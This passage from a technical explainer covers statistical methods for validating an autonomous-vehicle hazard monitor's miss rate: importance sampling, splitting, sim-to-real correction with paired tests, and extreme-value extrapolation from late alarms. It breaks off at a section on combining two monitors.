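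The bound is often too pessimistic for smaller changes. If fog rises from 1.0% to 1.1% of encounters and clear weather falls by the same amount, the distance is 0.001, so the bound allows the miss rate to rise from 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³. But if the new fog resembles the old fog, no condition has become more than 1.1 times as common, so the miss rate can rise by at most a tenth, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The larger increase is possible only if the extra 0.1% includes encounters that were absent or much rarer in the test.

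A team can collect new data before operating conditions change, but only if it expects the change. Sinha and colleagues suggest running calibration trials before an aircraft whose network was trained on images of American runways flies to Europe. The strength of their guarantee depends on the number of trials, not on the size of the network, so calibration needs far less data than retraining.

### What checks on the operational profile can repair

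Strigini and Littlewood recommend comparing the test profile with data from later use, and warn that there is no definitive way to measure its accuracy. If the comparison shows that night driving is more common than expected, the team can recalculate the miss rate with new weights, without repeating the tests. New weights can't supply results for conditions the team never tested, and they don't correct a faulty reference.

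The checks can also miss small differences. Strigini and Littlewood describe one such check, the Kolmogorov test, which finds the largest gap between the expected and observed cumulative distributions of a single quantity, such as image brightness. With 30,000 encounters, a gap has to exceed about 0.8 percentage points, or 80 times the running example's limit, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Lowering this threshold to the limit itself, 10⁻⁴, would take about 185 million encounters, and the check would still cover only brightness.

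For this reason, Strigini and Littlewood say, small errors in the operational profile that hardly affect a claim of 10⁻³ can seriously undermine a claim of 10⁻⁶. They add that new features can change how often the old ones are used. Likewise, retraining the camera network changes the monitor's operational profile, even if the roads and weather stay the same.

A developer can also keep the car out of untested conditions. If 1 hazard encounter in 1,000 would happen in snow, and the car recognises snow and refuses to drive in 95% of those cases, w falls from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. That leaves half of the permitted 10⁻⁴ for the tested conditions, so the developer needs about 59,900 encounters without a miss, as well as evidence that the car does refuse in 95% of those cases.

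## Importance sampling and splitting

In simulation, a team can choose which hazard encounters the monitor faces. If the team samples encounters at their natural frequencies, the monitor raises a correct alarm in nearly every run, so most runs add little information. Importance sampling and splitting concentrate the runs on encounters that the monitor is likely to miss, then correct for this to estimate the miss rate under the operational profile. This estimate describes the monitor's performance in simulation and does not show that the simulator is accurate.

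### The cost of plain simulation

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws n encounters at random from the operational profile and reports the share that the monitor missed. If the true probability of a miss is p, the standard error of this estimate, relative to p, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

Setting this to 10% gives n ≈ 100/p. The test then contains about 100 misses, a count that typically varies by about 10 in either direction. At the running example's limit of 10⁻⁴, the estimate takes 1 million encounters. If each lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs in real time, one computer needs 116 days. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, it needs 32 years.

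A zero-miss test takes only 29,956 encounters because it shows that the miss rate is below a limit without measuring it. A team needs an estimate of the rate to compare two versions of a monitor or add up the risks from several hazards.

### What to vary and what to measure

To use either method, the team has to describe each encounter with a set of numbers, x. For the stopped car at dusk, x could contain the brightness, the fog density, the car's colour, the speed of approach and the camera noise in each frame. The operational profile gives each x a natural probability, p(x).

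The team also needs a score that shows how close the monitor came to a miss. Many monitors compute an alarm value for each frame and raise the alarm when that value exceeds a threshold. A natural score is the margin, which is the highest alarm value reached before it is too late to brake, minus the threshold. A large margin means a clear alarm in time, and a margin of zero or less is a miss.

The simulation gives the miss rate directly only if every simulated x is a hazard encounter. If it starts before the camera loses the stopped car, a miss requires two rare events in sequence. Suppose the camera loses the car in 1 approach out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of those cases. Only 1 approach in 10 million then ends in a miss, and the team has to divide that probability by 1 in 1,000 to get the miss rate.

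### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws encounters from a different distribution, q(x), in which misses are more common. It gives each miss a weight of p(x)/q(x) to compensate:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × sum of miss(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here miss(x) is 1 if the monitor misses the hazard and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 hazard encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where the monitor misses 10% of hazards, and it misses none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is then 10⁻⁴. The team simulates fog in half of the runs, which makes it 500 times as common as in real use, so each miss in fog gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are in fog and about 500 of those are misses. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Reaching a standard error of 10% of the miss rate takes about 1,900 runs, compared with about 1 million without importance sampling.

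The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true miss rate on average over many repetitions. To see why, average one weighted result over q:

sum of q(x) × miss(x) × p(x)/q(x) = sum of p(x) × miss(x) = m

The q(x) cancels wherever it isn't zero, so q only needs to cover every possible miss. If q gives some misses a probability of zero, those misses drop out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) has a stricter requirement, that q cover everything p can produce.

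The savings can be enormous for rarer events. Suppose the monitor misses a hazard only when the glare, x, exceeds 4.75, and x follows a standard normal distribution. The probability is about 10⁻⁶, so plain simulation needs 98 million runs for a standard error of 10%. If the team draws x from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 instead, half of the runs are misses. Each has a weight of e^(−4.75x + 11.28), which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the boundary and smaller beyond it. A formula in Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, gives the variance of one weighted result, relative to the square of its mean, as

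e^(γ²) × Φ̄(2γ) / Φ̄(γ)² − 1

where γ is 4.75 and Φ̄(γ) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds γ. The result is 5.4, so the team needs 5.4 / 0.1², or about 540 runs.

Realistic encounters have hundreds of variables, and a good q changes only those that can make a miss more likely. Changing the others makes the weights vary more, so the team needs more runs. For example, if q also shifts the noise in 100 camera frames by half a standard deviation each, and this noise doesn't affect whether the monitor misses, the team would need about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times as many runs.

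### Searching for a good q

The ideal q contains only misses, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal m, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing m, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

1. Choose a family of adjustable distributions, such as normal distributions with any centre, and start close to natural conditions.
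2. Simulate encounters from the current distribution and rank them by how close they came to a miss.
3. Keep the worst few percent and weight them by p(x)/q(x).
4. Adjust the distribution to fit these weighted cases as closely as possible.
5. Repeat until the worst cases are actual misses, then draw a fresh sample from the final distribution and compute the estimate.

In the monitor test, the smallest margins in the first round might come from grey cars at dusk. The second round would include more grey cars and darker scenes, and the third might produce the first misses. The method's name comes from the measure of fit in step 4. Gao and Karniadakis describe a refinement that replaces the sharp line between failure and success with a gradual one, so it can also use the runs that the basic method discards.

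### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting doesn't need a q. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ can be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten of the cases that reached the stage before:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

Structural engineers call one form of the method subset simulation. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain how the boundaries between stages are set during the simulation. For the monitor, the team first simulates random hazard encounters and finds the margin that separates the worst 10% from the rest. It then makes slightly changed copies of those encounters, for example with a little less light or a different speed. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change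 keeps the copies in their natural proportions, and the team discards any change that brings the margin back above the boundary. The worst 10% of the copies then set the next boundary. The process ends when the boundary reaches zero, and the team calculates the share of copies in the last stage that are misses.

If the runs within each stage were independent, six stages of about 5,400 runs each, or 32,400 in total, would give a standard error of 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, splitting would take four stages of 3,600 runs, or 14,400 in total. In practice it takes more runs because the copies resemble the encounters they came from. Helal and Elvira describe this dependence as a drawback of the method.

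Splitting also relies on a score that falls gradually before a miss. If dirt covers the lens and the monitor goes from a large margin to a miss in one step, the earlier stages give no warning.

### Tests that estimated a probability

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving programs. It simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. The program under test drove one vehicle, and neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. Each run varied the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and the rare event was a score below a chosen threshold.

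The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues tested a driving program that mainly used lidar, comparing 100,000 runs of each method with a baseline of 1.3 million plain runs. The table gives the estimated probabilities in units of 10⁻⁵, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
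|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

The comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to find q, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error in the first row would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.9. The method did save work on a second driving program, which steered by camera. O'Kelly and colleagues limited that search for q to 20,000 runs because simulating the camera images made each run about 15 times slower. Another 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would need about 177,000 runs to estimate that rate with the same precision.

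A much larger speed-up came in 2023 from Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others, who trained simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes uneventful stretches from the training data and keeps the dangerous moments. The trained traffic therefore drives naturally most of the time and acts dangerously only when it matters, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a real car driving among virtual traffic on two test tracks. The university says the method reduces the required test miles by 99.99%, which would be a factor of 10,000. In a monitor test, a similar program could control when glare appears or a lorry blocks the view.

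Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a car overtaking two others and estimated the probability of a crash within 20 seconds. The sampler uses surrogate models, simple driving programs that stand in for the car under test, to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. For one car, plain simulation took 123 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, which implies a rate of roughly 3 in 10 million. An equal mixture of three surrogates took 4.46 million tests, or 28 times fewer. Adjusting the mixture to the car under test reduced this to 2.78 million, 44 times fewer than plain simulation, and the adjustment took only 38,000 tests.

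### Tests that only find failures

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The lengthwise error had a standard deviation of 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They chose the errors as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor might produce, not as a model of a particular sensor.

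Warner and colleagues found no collisions in 2,000 runs of plain simulation. They then tried two learned failure samplers, which are programs that learn from earlier runs which errors lead to a collision. Adaptive stress testing trains a program by rewarding it for causing collisions with errors that are as likely as possible. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generator of random errors, keeps the 30% of its outputs that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion-based failure sampling in 3.1%.

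Both percentages are collision rates under the errors that each sampler had learned to produce. Warner and colleagues did not reweight them, so neither is the probability of a collision under the original error model. The only evidence about that probability comes from the plain simulation, which had no collisions and so gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%.

Diffusion-based sampling was more informative than the other sampler, despite its lower success rate. The other sampler's collisions all followed a similar pattern and required much less probable errors. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

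Such a search can still help with a later estimate. A team that runs it on a monitor, using the margin as the score, learns some of the conditions in which the monitor misses hazards and can build a q that covers them, but doesn't learn whether there are other such conditions.

### When q overlooks a way of missing

Suppose the monitor from the glare example also misses hazards in darkness. The brightness x follows a standard normal distribution, and the monitor misses when x is above 4.75 or below −4.5. The probability of a miss is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ from glare and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ from darkness, so the true miss rate is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. The team knows only about glare and draws 540 brightness values from the normal distribution centred at 4.75.

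The estimate is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true rate, with a computed standard error of about 10%. Nothing in the results looks wrong, because all the misses are glare misses with similar weights.

The estimator is still unbiased, since q gives every brightness some probability. But a miss in darkness would occur only once in about 10²⁰ runs, and its weight would be more than 10¹⁴, so practically every estimate that anyone could compute this way is too low. Arief and colleagues prove that this happens in general for two regions of this kind. The estimate settles on the probability of the known region, and the computed error stays small.

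They also observed the problem in existing methods. In a two-variable example, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of two important failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the computed relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Helal and Elvira describe the same weakness in a version of subset simulation that searches with one distribution at a time, because its samples can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss the others.

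Driving simulations show the same effect. When Yang and colleagues built their sampler from one overly cautious surrogate, the estimate stayed below the crash rate found by plain simulation, because the surrogate never got into some situations where the tested car crashed. O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain a milder case, since their cross-entropy estimate at a threshold of 0.19 is 19% below the baseline, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain one such gap among four comparisons, but so could a kind of accident that the sampler missed.

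### Mixing several distributions

The simplest remedy is to combine distributions that cover different kinds of misses. In the brightness example, the team could draw half of the values from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 and half from one centred at −4.5. The estimate would then be correct, and a standard error of 10% would take about 690 runs instead of 540. Arief and colleagues got good estimates in their two-variable example after giving the cross-entropy method two normal distributions instead of one. Yang and colleagues used an equal mixture of three surrogates and found the right crash rate for all three cars they tested.

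This works if the mixture covers every important kind of miss. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often, so that the search explores further before it settles. They gradually reduce its share as the search proceeds. The wider search is less likely to overlook an important kind of miss, but it still can.

### Keeping some natural encounters

A team can also draw part of its sample from the operational profile itself. If a share α of the runs comes from the special distribution s and the rest from p, then

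q(x) = α × s(x) + (1 − α) × p(x)

and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.9, the largest possible weight is 10, compared with more than 10¹⁴ in the example above.

This limits the damage from an oversight, but the overlooked misses are still hard to find because they appear only in the natural part of the sample, at their natural frequency. In the brightness example, a tenth of the runs would be natural, and the team would need about 8.8 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss in darkness. If it stopped after 540 runs, the estimate would almost certainly still be too low.

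Bounded weights do allow an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs, even if s is badly chosen. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from an inequality that takes the observed variance into account. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

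where N is the number of runs, Z the weighted estimate, V the observed variance of the weighted results and W the largest possible weight.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car that has to brake behind another and on a simulated four-rotor drone. In the braking test, the true failure rate was about 0.85%. The gap between their bound and this rate shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs, whereas the gap for the exact binomial bound from plain simulation shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. For the drone, which failed in about 1.37% of cases, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

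These failure rates are around 100 times the running example's limit, and the bound is less useful at 10⁻⁴. If the monitor misses nothing, Z and V are zero, so only the last term remains. At 95% confidence, reducing that term to 10⁻⁴ takes more than 86,000 runs, even with W close to 1. The exact zero-miss test takes about a third as many.

The new bound can help with a monitor that is closer to the limit. For example, a monitor with a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ needs 314,000 encounters in a plain test to have a 95% chance of passing. If all of its misses occur in a known kind of encounter that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total, and the team draws 15% of its runs from that kind, the monitor needs about 227,000 runs for the same chance. The reduction is modest because the last term in the formula doesn't depend on how well the team has chosen s.

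### Surrounding the misses with a certified set

Arief and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that if a set of conditions causes a failure, any more extreme set does too. For the monitor, this would mean that if it catches a stopped car at a certain level of fog and darkness, it also catches the car whenever there is less of both. Each caught hazard then rules out misses in a box of milder conditions. The conditions outside all the boxes form an outer set, which must contain every miss.

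The team next estimates the natural probability of the outer set, which is an upper bound on the miss rate. The set has an explicit description, so software can search for all of its most probable points and centre part of q on each. The estimate needs no further runs of the monitor, because the description alone determines whether a new x lies inside the set.

The bound is safe but can be much too high. With the boxes alone, the outer set had such a jagged edge that one car-following test needed 5,644 centres. Arief and colleagues used a neural network to draw a smoother edge outside the jagged one, which reduced the number to 42. In a random-walk example, the smoother version gave an upper bound up to 2.5 times the true probability.

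Arief and colleagues calculate that, if the assumption holds, 1,000 runs of the car-following test could determine whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸. A zero-crash test would need 300 million runs.

Real driving software may not satisfy the assumption. Li and colleagues call a similar property rationality, meaning that an autopilot which passes a difficult test also passes easier ones of the same kind. Most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked rationality and consistency within a manoeuvre. A monitor could easily lack them too. For example, it might raise the alarm in thick fog because the whole image has low contrast, but miss the car in thin fog because the image looks normal enough. Testers who relied on the assumption would then wrongly conclude from one caught hazard in thick fog that the monitor catches the hazard in all thinner fog.

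### What a clean sample from q means

If the monitor misses nothing in n runs from q, the importance-sampling estimate is zero, and so is its computed standard error, so the team needs an upper bound instead. It can't apply the rule of three directly, because 3/n is a bound on how often the monitor misses hazards under q, not in natural driving. To convert it, the team has to multiply by the largest weight that any miss could have:

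m ≤ largest weight × 3/n

In the fog example, where half of the runs are in fog, a fog encounter has a weight of 0.002. If the team knew that the monitor never misses hazards outside fog, 59 runs without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴. If misses could also happen in clear weather, the largest weight would be about 2, because q makes clear weather half as common as it is naturally. The team would then need about 59,900 runs without a miss, twice as many as in a plain zero-miss test.

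A better choice of q can't avoid this problem if the team knows nothing about where the misses are. The probabilities under q must add up to 1, so making some encounters more common makes others rarer. If the encounters are varied enough, some group will always make up 10⁻⁴ of natural encounters and at most 10⁻⁴ of simulated ones. A monitor that missed exactly that group would have at least a 5% chance of getting through 29,955 runs without a miss. So if the team assumes nothing about the monitor, no choice of q can give 95% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁴ with fewer runs than the plain zero-miss test.

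At ten seconds per run, the plain test takes three and a half days on one computer, so at this limit a team has time to run it first. The team can then use importance sampling to measure the misses in the conditions it already suspects.

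## Carrying results from simulation and near misses to the road

A clean zero-miss test in a simulator supports a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴ for simulated hazards only. The miss rate on the road also depends on how the simulator differs from reality:

real miss rate = simulated miss rate + gap

More runs and importance sampling make the first term more precise but leave the second unchanged. Suppose a team could run every encounter twice, once on the road and once in simulation, and the monitor's results differed in 1 encounter in 1,000. In the worst case, the monitor catches all those hazards in simulation and misses them on the road, so its real miss rate could be 10⁻³, ten times the running example's limit, even if a billion simulated runs contained no miss. To prove a miss rate below 10⁻⁴ from simulation, the team has to show that these road-only misses happen in fewer than 1 encounter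 in 10,000.

### Why perception is hard to simulate

A test of planning software can leave out the sensors and give the planner a list of objects. A test of a perception monitor has to include images, because a miss may depend on glare from a wet road, drops on the lens or a reflection in the back of a tanker.

Real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware, so Warner and colleagues instead used an upper limit on the errors in their truck tests. They argued that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. This requires that smaller errors never lead to worse outcomes, but the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested often passed a hard test and failed an easier one. The argument also doesn't carry over well to camera images, because adding noise to an image would not reproduce a reflection that makes a lorry look like open sky.

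*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving programs in the simulator CARLA, pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic. It can therefore show how a change in the scene affects a program even if the simulated failure rates are wrong, but it does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to compute a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, with a stated confidence. This limit applies to how quantities such as position and speed respond to the controls, but not to camera images.

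### Running the same encounters twice

A team can measure the gap by running a sample of encounters both on the road and in simulation. It might stage them on a track and recreate them, or reconstruct recorded drives. Counting a miss as 1 and a caught hazard as 0, the team then computes

estimated miss rate = average of (road − simulation) over the pairs + average over extra simulated runs

In this method, called prediction-powered inference, the first term (the rectifier) corrects the simulator's bias. The estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, provided that both the pairs and the extra runs follow the operational profile.

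Suppose a prototype monitor is tested on 10,000 encounters, each run both on the road and in simulation. It misses 100 on the road and 110 in simulation, and 90 of these are the same encounters. The rectifier is the road miss rate minus the simulated one, (100 − 110) / 10,000, or −0.1 percentage points. In a million extra simulated runs the monitor misses 1.15%, so adding the rectifier gives an estimated road miss rate of 1.05%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.056 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the road results alone. Without the simulator, the team would need about 32,000 road encounters for the same precision.

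If the two sets of misses have only one encounter in common, the standard error rises to 0.14 points, so the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

The method of control variates avoids that loss by multiplying every simulated result by a weight, which is close to zero when the simulator is uninformative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that with the best weight the variance of the estimate is

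(V / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where V is the variance of a single road result, n the number of pairs, k the number of extra simulated runs and ρ the correlation between road and simulation. When misses are rare and equally common in both, ρ is roughly the share of road misses that the simulation reproduces. The table assumes that k is much larger than n.

| Correlation | Variance that remains | Pairs that replace 1,000 road tests |
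|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 20 |

### When the pairs contain no misses

These formulas describe how precisely a team can measure a miss rate, but they only work if the tests include some misses. If a monitor misses nothing in either version of the n pairs, the rectifier and its computed variance are both zero. By the rule of three, road-only misses could still be as common as 3/n. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956 pairs, but the road tests in those pairs are already a complete zero-miss test, so the simulator doesn't reduce the road testing needed.

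If a monitor has a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ and all its misses come from an effect that the simulator lacks, it will pass every simulated run. Only road encounters can reveal the problem, and a better formula can't change that.

Simulation can help more when a monitor's miss rate is not far below the 10⁻⁴ target. Suppose the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ both on the road and in simulation, and the team has measured the simulated rate precisely. The road rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of road-only misses, which are hazards the monitor misses on the road but catches in simulation. If about 60,000 pairs of road and simulated encounters include no road-only misses, the team can bound the rate of such misses at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which brings the total to 10⁻⁴. A road test alone would need 314,000 encounters to give this monitor a 95% chance of passing.

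The 60,000 pairs will contain about three road misses, and the monitor has to miss the same hazards in simulation. If the simulator reproduces 90% of road misses, there is a 74% chance that it reproduces every road miss in the pairs.

### Savings on cars and robots

Luo, Yang and colleagues applied control variates to real drives that a simulator had reconstructed from sensor logs. They estimated the average closest distance between the car and another vehicle at intersections. With 138 pairs of real and reconstructed drives and 781 extra simulated runs, they reached a precision that would have taken 807 real drives without simulation.

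In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. Each comparison had 60 pairs. The table combines their results with those of Luo, Yang and colleagues.

| What the test measured | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
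| Robot arm trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm trained on seven objects | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same arm, without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Walking robot's speed error | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

More simulation can't make up for too few pairs. Badithela and colleagues increased the simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, but their best method stopped improving within the first 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

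A learned correction can improve a weak simulator. For the walking robot, Luo, Yang and colleagues used some of the pairs to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. The correlation rose to about 0.6. But the pairs used for training could no longer count towards the estimate, so the variance fell by only 6%, about as much as it would have with 13 more robot tests.

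In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement for pairs. They trained a network on related data to predict a driving program's results, then corrected its predictions with tests from the target conditions. Using American data reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15% to 20%. In another test, which used a detailed simulation in place of the road, records of five earlier software versions reduced the variance for the newest version by 38.4%. With those records, 200 evaluations of the newest version gave about the same precision as 325 without them. The related data can come from anywhere, but the samples in the final estimate still have to come from the conditions in which the program will be used.

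Developers are also starting to replace hand-built simulators with world models, networks that generate video of what would happen next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that errors in both the world model and the program that judges the outcome can affect the evaluation, so it too needs checking against paired real results. One study in the survey used more than 1,600 real trials to check predictions for eight versions of a robot's software.

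These savings all apply to averages of results that vary from test to test, such as a distance or a frequent failure. Luo, Yang and colleagues say that rare extremes are critical to safety but outside the scope of their method. Their confidence intervals also rely on an estimated variance, which can be too small. When Badithela and colleagues checked intervals of this kind, using one simulator in place of reality, the intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any sample size, but for a clean record these can't improve on the zero-miss rule either.

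### Extrapolating from late alarms

A zero-miss test treats an alarm with three seconds to spare the same as one with a tenth of a second to spare. If many alarms come at the last moment, the monitor is probably close to missing hazards, and a team can use that information without a simulator.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large values. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with a coastal barrier that has to withstand the highest sea level of the next 100 years when engineers have only 10 years of measurements. For a monitor, it works as follows:

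1. For each hazard encounter, record how long before the last useful moment the alarm came. The last useful moment is the latest time at which braking still prevents harm.
2. Choose a threshold, such as half a second to spare, and keep only the alarms that came later than that.
3. Measure how far each of these alarms went past the threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the results. For a wide range of data, this family of curves describes the values beyond a high threshold.
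4. Extend the fitted curve to the last useful moment and read off the probability of being too late.

With k late alarms among n encounters, the result is

P(too late) = (k / n) × (1 + ξa / σ)^(−1/ξ)

where a is the time from the threshold to the last useful moment, σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−a/σ).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 alarms came with less than half a second to spare, and the best fit has σ = 0.08 seconds and ξ = 0. The estimated probability of a miss is then 0.02 × e^(−6.25), or 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is well below the limit, and the team obtained it without having seen a miss.

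The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With the same σ, it rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ at ξ = 0.1 and falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ at ξ = −0.1. With 200 late alarms, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so both values are consistent with the data. Allowing for errors in both σ and ξ, the usual approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The rule of three gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the same 10,000 encounters, so the improvement is modest.

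If the team assumes that ξ is zero, the bound drops to 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the monitor passes with a third of the encounters that a zero-miss test requires. This reduction comes from an assumption about the shape of the curve in a region where the team has no data.

### Near misses in traffic

The best-documented vehicle studies extrapolate from near-collisions to collisions. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used 250,000 km of human driving to estimate how often rear-end collisions would happen. Their estimate was reasonable compared with crash statistics. Seeing no collisions over that distance would only show that they happen less than once per 83,000 km.

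The choice of measure made a large difference. Time to collision worked less well than measures of how close the car came to the point where a collision was unavoidable, such as the share of its available braking that it needed. The last moment at which a monitor can usefully detect a hazard is a similar point.

The method gives a confidence interval that includes the extra uncertainty of extrapolating beyond the recorded events. But the interval is reliable only if the threshold is right, and the choice of threshold affected the result. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung considers this plausible because they were trained test drivers. Crash statistics for ordinary drivers can't show which fit was right.

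Later work has moved towards automated cars. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) proposes tracking near-collisions in a fleet and stopping operation if the predicted collision rate is too high. In a simulated example, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system compared with waiting for actual collisions. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* applies the braking measure to field data from Volvo cars and produces confidence intervals for the mean time between failures. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), researchers have used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

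Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to reduce field testing. They found that each had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Li and colleagues say that, for near misses in general, a risk inferred from a substitute measure is very different from a violation that testers observed.

### Misses without a near miss

Extrapolating from late alarms to misses assumes that the same process produces both, with misses as the extreme case. As fog thickens, for example, a monitor may need more frames to recognise an obstacle, so its alarms come later and later until one comes too late. But a monitor may also fail to register an obstacle at all while raising all its other alarms early, which leaves no late alarms to extrapolate from.

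Suppose that, besides the late alarms in the example, the monitor gives no alarm in 1 encounter out of 10,000 because a reflection hides the obstacle completely. The true miss rate is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 encounters include no such case, in which case the team would still estimate a miss rate of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Near misses may be scarce even when a perception error is only partial. In one set of 300 simulated runs by Warner and colleagues, the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision 19 times and collided in nine of those cases. That leaves ten near misses, hardly more than the number of crashes they were supposed to predict. The sampler had learned to cause collisions, however, so the natural ratio could be quite different.

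Near-miss measurements can overlook the same hazards as the monitor. Åsljung's studies used the car's own sensors to measure how close it came to other vehicles, and the 2017 thesis leaves the effect of sensor errors to future work. If the camera and the monitor both overlook a parked lorry and the car happens to pass it, the log contains neither an alarm nor a near miss. Near-miss measurements therefore need an independent reference as much as a zero-miss test does.

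A team can still use the method for misses that develop gradually, such as those caused by fading light, thickening fog or a slowly worsening view through a dirty lens, as long as the test includes those conditions. Sudden failures need a separate limit:

miss rate ≤ bound on late alarms + bound on missing alarms

If every test encounter produced an alarm, the second bound is again about 3/n. A total of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires more than 29,956 encounters, unless the team has other evidence that the monitor can't miss an obstacle completely.

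## Whether two monitors can be multiplied together

Instead of proving that one monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000, a developer could install two weaker monitors and have the car respond if either raises an alarm. The pair then misses a hazard only if both monitors miss it. The argument for testing them separately has four steps:

1. Monitor A catches all the hazards in a test of 2,995 encounters, so it misses at most 1 in 1,000.
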